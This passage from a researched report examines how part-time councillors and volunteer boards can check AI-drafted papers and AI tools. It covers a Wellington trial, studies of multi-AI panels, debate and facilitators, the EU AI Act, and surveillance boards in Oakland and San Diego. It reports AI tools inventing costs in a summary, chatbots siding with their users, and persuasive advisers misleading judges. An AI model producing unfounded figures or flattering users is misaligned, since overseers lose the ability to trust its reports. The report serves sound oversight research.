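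| Look up ten references at random | 40 (4 each) | Arithmetic, and one experiment on opening sources |
| Ask the clerk or a specialist about doubtful points | 35 | Inference from real cases |
| Record a decision and what else was consulted | 20 (4 each) | Experiments on accountability, with mixed results |
| **Total** | **300** | |

The times in the plan are estimates, and nobody has tested the plan as a whole. We also can't add up the benefits of the separate steps, because two steps may catch the same error.

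The ten references should come from whichever of the member's papers relies most on references. If none of them has references, the member can compare ten figures with the original documents instead. A member who knows which claim the recommendation depends on should check that claim first and choose the rest at random.

Members should keep the 35 minutes for questions even when time is short. No experiment supports this step, but one call would have exposed Kingsland's wrong fee. Where open-meeting laws restrict talk between members, each member can send questions to the clerk, who can share the answers with everyone at the meeting.

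A member with only two hours should take two items through all the steps instead of rushing through five. The chair then has to decide which items will go unread, and should list them for the council before it votes.

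## Can AI help part-time overseers check AI?

AI can probably help part-time members check AI-drafted papers when it points them to something they can look up, such as a page number or a missing document. A second AI opinion on whether to approve a paper is much less useful, because the second AI may make the same mistakes as the first. None of the experiments below tested either use on a real council. A trial on a real council paper in New Zealand produced a summary with serious errors.

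### The case for giving councillors their own AI

In a 2025 proposal, the New Zealand Initiative points out that most councillors are part-time, while the officials who write their papers work full-time, know the history and choose which options to present. A researcher for each councillor would help, but most councils couldn't afford that. An AI tool could do some of the same work cheaply.

The proposal describes a councillor who receives 600 pages on a Friday for a meeting on Tuesday. At two minutes a page, reading them would take 20 hours. With AI, the councillor could find the main decisions, compare them with the council's earlier positions and prepare questions for officials. The Initiative wants councillors to keep the final say, and to learn the basics of council business first so that they don't trust AI uncritically.

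This argument is reasonable whether or not AI drafted the papers. Planning committees already follow their officials' advice about nine times in ten, and an AI adviser independent of those officials could give members reasons to disagree. The Initiative concedes that an AI tool provided by the council might favour the council's own material, which would defeat the purpose.

### The Wellington trial

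The Initiative illustrates its proposal with a 68-page transport-plan paper that Wellington's councillors received in December 2024. The scenario is imaginary, so no councillor relied on the results, but an appendix prints an AI tool's answers to four prompts, one each for a summary, a list of flaws, questions for officials and an economist's view.

The Initiative concludes that a councillor with these answers would understand the proposal better and notice subtle flaws, but it does not report checking the answers against the paper. The paper is in the public agenda, Wellington City Council's *Ordinary Meeting of Te Kaunihera o Pōneke* (2024), and a comparison shows that the summary was wrong about most of what councillors were voting on.

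| | AI summary | Council paper |
|---|---|---|
| Vision to adopt | A slogan about people and nature, which is the vision for the whole city | A statement about central city streets |
| Decisions | Fund bus and cycle routes, and adopt policies such as congestion charges | Adopt the vision and tell officials to write a transport plan |
| Cost | $150 million, $300 million and $250 million in three phases | $300,000, already in the budget |
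| Length of the plan | Ten years | "XX years" in an attachment, where nobody had filled in the number |
| Public consultation | Already reflected in the plan | Planned for 2026, once there is a draft |

The three sums add up to $700 million, more than 2,300 times the actual budget, and none of them appears in the paper. The same AI tool's list of flaws correctly gave the budget as $300,000 and included a lack of robust costings for later phases. The tool may have written the summary from general knowledge of transport plans without properly reading the document, but that is a guess.

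A councillor could have found the main errors in about four minutes by reading the first two pages of the paper, where officials set out its purpose, budget, vision and recommendations.

Noticing what the AI left out would have taken longer. A panel of four independent transport specialists had reviewed the officials' work, and its short report is the last attachment. The panel found that officials had not been able to finish the first phase, and that there was no completed plan or vision for it to review. It also warned that nobody fully understood how rebuilding the city's main shopping street would affect the rest of the central network. The officials' covering report lists the panel's recommendations but leaves out these conclusions.

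The panel also wanted the finished plan within 12 months, while officials aimed to have a draft ready for consultation in 2026. A councillor could have asked a hard question about that difference. The AI listed ten flaws and fifteen questions, none of which mentioned the panel.

AI has improved a lot since this trial, so we can't infer from these errors how often a current model would fail on the same paper. The trial is better evidence about the people using the AI. A think tank published these answers as an example of good scrutiny, apparently without comparing them with two pages of the original. That looks like automation complacency, although the Initiative may have just wanted to print the output unedited.

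### From the staff's AI to the member's own

A councillor who defers to a personal chatbot instead of the staff's AI is no more independent. In one respect the councillor is worse off, because colleagues can't correct a summary they never see. A councillor who relied on the Wellington summary could have argued at the meeting about a $700 million programme that nobody had proposed.

The councillor's prompt also affects the answer. An AI tool asked for flaws will probably list some whether the paper is good or bad. Following up all 25 flaws and questions in the Wellington trial, at five minutes each, would take more than two hours. A council could test its prompt on an old paper that turned out well. If the AI lists ten flaws in that paper, a list of ten for the next paper is no reason to vote against it. Chatbots also tend to side with their users, as ChatGPT did in the donation experiment.

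These are good reasons to be careful, but a weak AI checker could still be better than the present arrangement. In the earlier worked example, a member working alone found only 7.5% of the errors in a packet, mostly because they had no time to open three-quarters of the items. Suppose an AI tool reads every item and flags a third of the errors, and the member can confirm only a quarter of those. The member then finds about 8% of the errors (1/3 × 1/4). If the tool gives page numbers and the member can confirm three-quarters, the share rises to 25%. In this example, the benefit depends as much on whether the member can confirm a flag as on how many errors the tool flags. The numbers are invented and leave out the time false alarms would waste.

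### Why a second model may add little

A council might try to catch one model's mistakes by having a second model check each paper. Suppose each model misses 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If they miss the same ones, 20% get past both, and the second model adds nothing.

Most pairs of models probably fall somewhere in between. Let *m* be the share of errors that each model misses, and *r* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. Then

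share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If each model misses 20% of errors (*m* = 0.2) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (*r* = 0.5), 12% of errors get past both. Out of every 100 errors, the first model misses 20 and the second catches 8 of those. It would catch 16 if its misses were independent of the first model's.

Models may share errors because they learned from much of the same text. Choosing a model from another company might reduce this overlap, but it won't help when the fault is in the paper itself. If an official leaves an objector's letter out of the paper, every model given that paper will lack the letter.

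A much weaker checker can therefore be more useful if it makes different mistakes. If a lay member finds only 30% of errors, but their misses are unrelated to the first model's, they find 6 of the 20 errors that the model missed and leave 14. A second model that finds 80% of errors by itself leaves more than 14 if *r* is above about 0.63, so the member would then add more. The member's check may take an hour, though, while running a second model takes minutes, so a council could sensibly do both.

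A council won't know *r* for its own papers, but it could roughly estimate it from the practice papers with planted errors described earlier. Suppose there are 50 planted errors and each model misses 10. If the models' misses were independent, they would have about two in common. If they have eight in common, the council would gain little by paying for the second model.

### Panels of one, three or five AIs

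People may also give too much weight to agreement between models. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 260 online participants in Japan. Each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

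Participants judged 73.7% of the incomes correctly with three AIs, compared with 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. Accuracy did not improve significantly on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

When a panel of three was unanimous and wrong, people found it hard to hold on to a correct answer of their own.

| Task | Kept own correct answer, three AIs unanimous | Kept own correct answer, AIs split |
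|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

Unanimity also made people more willing to accept a correction when they were wrong. On the income task, they switched to the right answer 90% of the time when all three AIs gave it, and 46% of the time when only two did.

It can be sensible to trust a panel of AIs more when they all agree. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. But if they always make the same mistakes, they are always unanimous and still right only 70% of the time. A councillor who sees three chatbots agree can't tell whether their errors are independent or shared.

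Tsuchiya and Baba's AIs were simple statistical models, with explanations written by GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show how much three current chatbots would agree about a council report. It does suggest that a council shouldn't simply take the majority answer. Disagreement could show members what to check, but only if they have evidence to check it against. When five AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve participants' answers on any task.

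### Debate between two models

A council could use AI debate instead of collecting verdicts. Two models defend different answers, and a judge who knows less about the question decides which is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong.

Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy. With stronger judges, accuracy reached 75.6%, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge. The judges in this comparison were AI models, so the figures are only a rough guide to how accurate a lay member would be.

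The researchers also made the AI advisers more persuasive. Judges who heard a single adviser became less accurate, because this helped wrong advisers more than right ones, while judges who heard two debaters became more accurate. If people respond in the same way, a councillor who consults one very articulate chatbot has reason to worry, and asking a second chatbot for the opposing case may help.

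Debate is most promising for a factual dispute, such as whether a site is in the flood zone, because each side can cite the map and a member can look at it. It can't settle whether a town should spend its money on a youth club or a car park. It also won't expose an error that both models share, since neither will raise it.

### AI that helps run the discussion

An AI facilitator is meant to help a group use what its members already know, rather than give a verdict on the paper. Researchers test this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member receives different facts and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. A council that divides its packet among named readers creates a similar problem, because one member may know about the objections and another about the costs.

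In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. Each member's own facts favoured the same city, which was only the second best. Some groups had no help, some saw a message asking everyone to share information, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, which prompted quiet members and kept track of the pros and cons.

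The AI improved the groups' discussions but not their decisions. AI-assisted groups mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without help, and every member contributed something new in 61% of AI-assisted groups, compared with 39% of groups without help. Among AI-assisted groups, 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without help and 30% of groups with a human facilitator, but these differences were not statistically significant.

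Many groups had enough information but didn't use it. If the AI-assisted groups had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city. Alsobay and colleagues found that groups' choices were more closely tied to facts about the city that had looked best at the start.

A later experiment did find that groups made better decisions with AI help. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates, some with GPT-5 as a facilitator. It could summarise the discussion, nudge quiet members or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It followed the conversation but never saw the facts about the candidates. The share of groups that reached the correct decision was 32.6% without the facilitator and 56.5% with it, whether it messaged the whole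 group or each member privately.

Some of this gain may have come from greater agreement. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to be unanimous. If the AI persuaded the third member in groups where two already had the right answer, a council that decides by majority would gain less.

The two tasks also differed in whether group members started out agreeing. Córdova and colleagues gave each member facts that pointed to a different candidate, so the groups had something to argue about from the start. In the city experiment, everyone began with the same wrong favourite. Councillors who have all read one AI-drafted report are more like the groups in the city experiment, whose decisions the facilitator didn't improve.

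The AI used all three techniques in the same discussions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the devil's advocate. Córdova and colleagues based the devil's advocate on a 2024 paper by Chiang and others, who had proposed one for groups that receive AI advice. Groups in the two facilitator experiments had no AI recommendation to assess, so the results can't show that a facilitator would stop a council from accepting a bad one. The participants were also strangers in a chatroom, and their task had a right answer, as in the earlier experiment with groups and a reoffending score.

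### What to ask the AI for

The most useful requests to an AI are for something a member can check without trusting it. Several such requests would have helped with errors in real council papers.

| Request to the AI | How the member checks the answer |
|---|---|
| List each decision and cost, with its page number | Open those pages |
| Give the main conclusion of every attachment | Compare the answer with the paper's list of attachments, then read the one that matters most |
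| Find figures or dates that differ between the report and its attachments | Look at both passages |
| List the legal steps required before the vote | Ask the clerk when the council completed each one |
| Name the figures that a specialist should confirm | Ask the specialist |

Asking for page numbers would have made the Wellington summary easy to check, because the $150 million figure isn't on any page. The second request would have led a councillor to the panel's report, because the paper names its three attachments. In Kingsland, a list of legal steps might have prompted someone to ask about the missing public hearing. Nobody has tested these requests on councillors.

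Page numbers help only if members open the pages, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source. Reading ten pages of a 68-page paper takes about 20 minutes, compared with two and a quarter hours for the whole paper. Those ten pages won't reveal everything the AI omitted, so members should still read the official summary and skim the headings.

A member who asks an AI whether to approve the paper, how to score it out of ten or what an economist would think of it mostly gets another verdict. The member can make the answer useful by asking which page or fact it depends on. If the AI can't name one, the member has no more evidence than before.

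A mistaken question from the AI also does less harm than a mistaken verdict. If the AI wrongly flags a fee as possibly annual, the clerk can correct the error in a minute. But if a member follows its mistaken advice to approve the fee, nobody gets a chance to correct the error before the vote.

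## Which duties can rules and shared services take over?

Outside specialists can take over much of the technical checking that lay members do badly, and some of the paperwork. They can't decide what a town's goals should be, and they can check only the papers that officials give them. Many governments rely instead on a simpler rule that a human must oversee the AI.

### The case against requiring a human overseer

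Green (2021) reviewed 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials can use their own discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which most people do badly. Police in London, for example, thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they really were. An agency can also get round a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone click "approve".

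Green also argues that these policies make bad systems look safe. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges remained free to depart from them. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county claimed that the tool had few if any unintended bad effects because its workers were willing to use their own discretion. When such a tool fails, it is easy to blame the worker who didn't override it instead of the company that sold it or the officials who bought it. A part-time council can provide the same kind of cover, because its approval sounds reassuring even if none of its members had time to read what they approved.

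But a person with the power to refuse can still be useful. Green concedes that Allegheny's staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and the judge in the Dane County bail trial was right to reject much of a harsh tool's advice. People can also notice some failures without training, such as a tool that gives every applicant the same score.

Most of Green's evidence is about people overriding single outputs. Deciding whether to use a system at all is probably easier for lay people, because they can look at a year of complaints, costs and known errors. Green also proposes reviewing whole systems. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to give evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned human oversight works, and then get approval through a democratic review. In a small town, the council would presumably do that review. The critique therefore supports having part-time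 members review whole systems more than it supports doing without them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some AI practices and sets conditions for the human overseers of the next tier, "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in education, asylum and criminal justice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite an official estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

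The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The organisation must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It must tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register.

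Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system, is the only psychological bias that the Act names. Developers must supply their systems in a form that lets overseers stay aware of this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the duty falls on the developer, although the bias arises in the office that uses the system. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because many decisions have no known right answer, which makes over-reliance hard to prove. Awareness may not help much anyway, since general warnings did little in experiments.

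The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted it in July. The new dates are:

| Date | What must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in education |
| 2 August 2028 | Systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product |
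| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if nobody has changed them |

A municipality that starts using a school admissions tool in November 2027 could therefore run it until August 2030 without meeting these duties, provided the tool's design doesn't change significantly.

Since February 2025, organisations have had a duty to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf, whatever the level of risk. Under the 2026 amendment, they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy. The wording does not make clear whether the duty covers a councillor who only votes on AI-drafted papers.

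For most councils, the high-risk duties will not cover the most common use of AI. A chatbot that drafts an ordinance, as in Kingsland, would probably not count as high-risk.

### A municipality with three employees

Suppose a village with a clerk, a caretaker and a part-time bookkeeper wants a tool to rank applications for its school. Article 26 has no exemption for small authorities, so the village would have to comply with it. The 2026 amendment simplifies several duties for small businesses but offers less help to local public authorities. The Commission must pay particular attention to their needs when it writes guidelines, and the EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire for assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights.

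Public bodies must make that assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended law, they can rely on an earlier assessment from a similar case. This would help the village a lot if a neighbour already uses the same tool.

| Duty | Could someone outside the village do it? |
|---|---|
| Check that the tool is on the EU register | Yes, once for every village that uses it |
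| Assess its effect on fundamental rights | Mostly, but the village has to add local differences |
| Oversee the tool with proper training | Probably |
| Give the overseer authority | No |
| Tell applicants about the tool | An outsider could write the letter, but the village has to send it |
| Suspend the tool if it presents a risk | An outsider could advise, but the village has to act |

The clerk, the obvious choice of overseer, would probably also run the tool and so would be checking their own work. The mayor has the authority but probably lacks the training. The Act requires overseers to be competent but doesn't require them to be employees, and it lets organisations arrange their own resources, so ten villages could probably share a trained overseer. No court has ruled on this, since the duty hasn't taken effect yet.

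Small public bodies in the United States have legal duties too. California's SB 34, a 2015 law, covers police agencies that use automated licence plate readers, cameras that record passing cars' number plates. These agencies must write a use policy and track how and when people access the data, according to The Oaklandside's *Some question whether Oakland's privacy commission is working* (2021). The same duties apply to a town with five officers and to a big city. Oakland found that writing a policy was easier than carrying it out.

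### Volunteers who review police technology

Oakland and San Diego already have something close to Green's remedy. Volunteers there review the surveillance technology that city departments want to buy or keep, and advise the city council, which decides. Unlike a parish council, these commissions serve large cities, and many of their members are specialists. San Diego reserves one seat for a computer specialist and another for an accountant or auditor, and the public broadcaster KPBS (2024) reported that these requirements make the seats hard to fill.

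Oakland's nine-member commission began in 2016 and soon changed how the police worked. At its second meeting, the police explained in public for the first time how they used devices that imitate a phone mast to locate people's phones. They had been using the devices for ten years. The commission drafted a policy that required warrants and yearly reports, and the council adopted it. The commission also uncovered a little-known agreement with the federal immigration agency, which the council later ended.

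The commission got stuck on licence plate readers. Its chair, Brian Hofer, had been asking for police records since 2019. In August 2021 the police produced some of them and admitted they had completed no audits for 2016 to 2018. They were also keeping scans for two years, although their own policy set a six-month limit. The commission had already recommended a two-year suspension of the readers, but a council committee had only ordered the police to hand over the documents. When a city official suggested a working group to settle the matter, no commissioner wanted to join. The next month, Hofer sued the city as an individual.

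The commissioners had no lawyer or investigator, and their only dedicated official also had other work. Seattle had three full-time employees working on its surveillance ordinance. Assuming each costs $150,000 a year, the total is $450,000 a year. Hofer decided that the Oakland model could not work without an inspector general, who could access the city's records on the volunteers' behalf.

The commission's workload is still heavy. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for the evening of 4 June lists at least twelve numbered items, including an annual report on video transmitters that the police had not used in 2025. In a three-hour meeting, twelve items would get 15 minutes each.

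San Diego passed a similar ordinance in 2022 and gave its departments one year to get their existing technology approved. They found hundreds of items that needed review, but by July 2023 none had gone to the council, which extended the deadline to September 2026, according to KPBS (2023). To meet the new deadline, the city would have had to review seven or eight technologies a month, StateScoop reported. By the time the ordinance was amended in 2024, only one technology had gone through the whole process, which took eight months, according to The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024).

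The rules caused some of the delay. Board members asked to see vendors' contracts, but the ordinance barred the police from seeking a contract until the board had reviewed the proposal. Voice of San Diego's *It's Time for City Hall to Hit Reset on Surveillance Oversight* (2023), an opinion piece by Oakland's chair at the time, blames the confusion partly on the members' lack of experience and training. Three members left in early 2024, partly out of frustration with the city, according to KPBS (2024).

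The board later sped up by reviewing technologies in groups. On 30 April 2026 it accepted 53 police technologies in a single report but rejected the licence plate readers until the police met its recommendations, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026). A city official expected the board to finish the remaining two dozen or so by September. In July the same official expected the review of these to start, not finish, by September, because departments were still preparing their documents, according to the board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026).

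The board accepted 53 technologies at once, and several residents at the April meeting warned it against rubber-stamping. It also made written recommendations and singled out the technology that seemed to worry residents most. A body with few hours should concentrate on the biggest risks. The board's timing is more open to criticism than the number it accepted, because accepting the technologies before the police had met its recommendations left the police with less reason to meet them.

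Reviewers also need to know which acquisitions to review. In December 2025 San Diego acquired Flock Nova, software that combines police data from several sources, without telling the board, the council or the public. Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) reports that the city had decided the software was exempt. The board's chair, Tim Blood, pointed out that volunteers don't know what the city is buying. The police say they are not using the software.

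Neither commission seems to have deferred too much to the police on licence plate readers. Their main problems were missing records, too few staff and too little time, and their members' expertise did not make up for them. A lay board with no staff would presumably do worse.

### Disclosing AI use in meeting papers

A note saying where officials used AI takes only a few minutes to write. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A council could therefore claim this exception for most of its papers, including some that the clerk only skimmed, which is the kind of loophole Green warns about.

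Any disclosure rule also depends on who decides what it covers. San Diego officials decided this themselves for Flock Nova, and the board learned of the contract from the press.

A simple AI-use label will become less useful as officials use AI more. If 19 papers in 20 have the same label, it won't help a member choose which ones to check. It would be better for each paper to list the parts that AI drafted and, for each important figure, name the person who checked it and the document they used. Anyone who hadn't checked a figure would then have to leave a gap or write something false.

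### Sharing a technical reviewer

Several town councils could share one specialist reviewer. If the reviewer cost £60,000 a year, including overheads, and worked 1,500 hours, the rate would be £40 an hour. Ten councils sharing equally would each pay £6,000 a year for 150 hours.

Paying a specialist could be good value. In the earlier building-contract example, a lay member with a detection rate of 0.02 for engineering errors saves £10 on average in an hour. A specialist with a detection rate of 0.6 would save £300, for £40 of their time. These figures are invented, but the specialist would still be worth paying if their detection rate were only 0.1.

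The smallest English councils spend under £1,000 a year, so even a hundredth of a reviewer's time, at £600, is too much for them. They would do better to split the cost of having a reviewer test a tool that many of them use. A 60-hour test would cost £2,400, or £24 per council if 100 councils shared it.

If the reviewer misses a fault, though, all 100 councils will have it. Members may also check less because they think an expert has already done it, as people did in the experiments on shared monitoring. A reviewer who tests a drafting tool won't know that a particular town has no heavy industrial zone. The report to members should therefore list what the reviewer did not check.

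### Checks by auditors and associations

An auditor can compare many councils at once, as Northern Ireland's did for planning committees. An audit of AI-drafted papers could sample 200 from different councils and count how many contain a serious error. If 5% did, the estimate would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points, assuming the auditor found every serious error.

Audits usually come too late to change the decisions they examine. Their main benefit would be to show other councils which kinds of paper most need checking.

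A municipal association could publish the results, along with examples of past errors and questions to ask vendors. Small governments have said they want training and examples from their peers, and an association has to write the material only once. But the association usually can't force a council to use the material or a vendor to hand over its records.

### Approvals that expire, and exemptions

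San Diego's council reviews its approvals of surveillance technology every year. In November 2026 it withdrew the police's authorisation to use technology from Flock Safety, which makes licence plate readers, and voted 5–2 to rescind the authorisation for its "Smart Streetlights" (KPBS, *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain*, 2026). Before the vote, the city had 505 plate readers at stake (Balc, *San Diego could become largest city to shut off all ALPR cameras*, 2026). The mayor can veto such a decision (Bowen, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*, 2026).

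The yearly review may not deserve much of the credit, because the board had advised against the readers in April, and by November Flock faced a public outcry across the country. But the review gave the council a regular occasion to change its mind.

Under a yearly review, a technology stays in use unless the council acts to stop it. Approvals that expired unless the council renewed them would give officials a strong reason to produce their records on time. In November 2025, Oakland's commission received a police report covering one database's use in 2024 (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2025).

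Expiry dates also create work. A council with ten AI tools and one-year approvals would have ten renewals a year, and might soon start passing them on the consent agenda. Three-year approvals for the less risky tools would mean fewer renewals.

Exempting small risks also saves time. San Diego's council exempted a police database and security cameras at public facilities from the board's review, Courthouse News reports. But every exemption gives officials a way to avoid review, as happened with Flock Nova. Exempting small bodies would be worse, because a tiny council can still sell its only playing field. A better test is how much harm an error would do and whether the council could reverse it.

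### Appeals by the people affected

Twelve of the policies in Green's review give people the right to ask a human to reconsider an automated decision. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use that right.

Suppose a tool leads a hardship fund to wrongly refuse grants to 20 people. If a quarter of them appeal and three in five of those succeed, three people get their grants and 17 don't. Nobody who received a grant by mistake will appeal. Appeals help the people who win them, but a low number of appeals doesn't show that the tool works. The fund could learn more by having someone recheck a random sample of refusals.

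Oakland's ordinance goes further and lets anyone sue the city, which is how Hofer could sue for the police records. But two months later, the case was still pending.

### What members have to keep

An outside reviewer can check the scores for two playground bids, but the council has to decide how much quality should count compared with price. Likewise, specialists can report how long San Diego police keep license plate reader data and how many crimes it helps solve, but they have no special authority to decide how much privacy residents should give up in return.

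Council members also have to be able to reject what the shared reviewer approves. Otherwise, they would just be deferring to the reviewer instead of the clerk or the AI.

Members of part-time oversight bodies also have to answer to the public. Residents can vote out a councillor, but not an auditor or a reviewer who works for 100 towns. Charity trustees rarely face voters, but they remain legally responsible for the charity even when they follow expert advice. A councillor can reasonably tell residents that an engineer checked the drainage calculation for new houses, but should be able to explain without the engineer's help why the town wants them.
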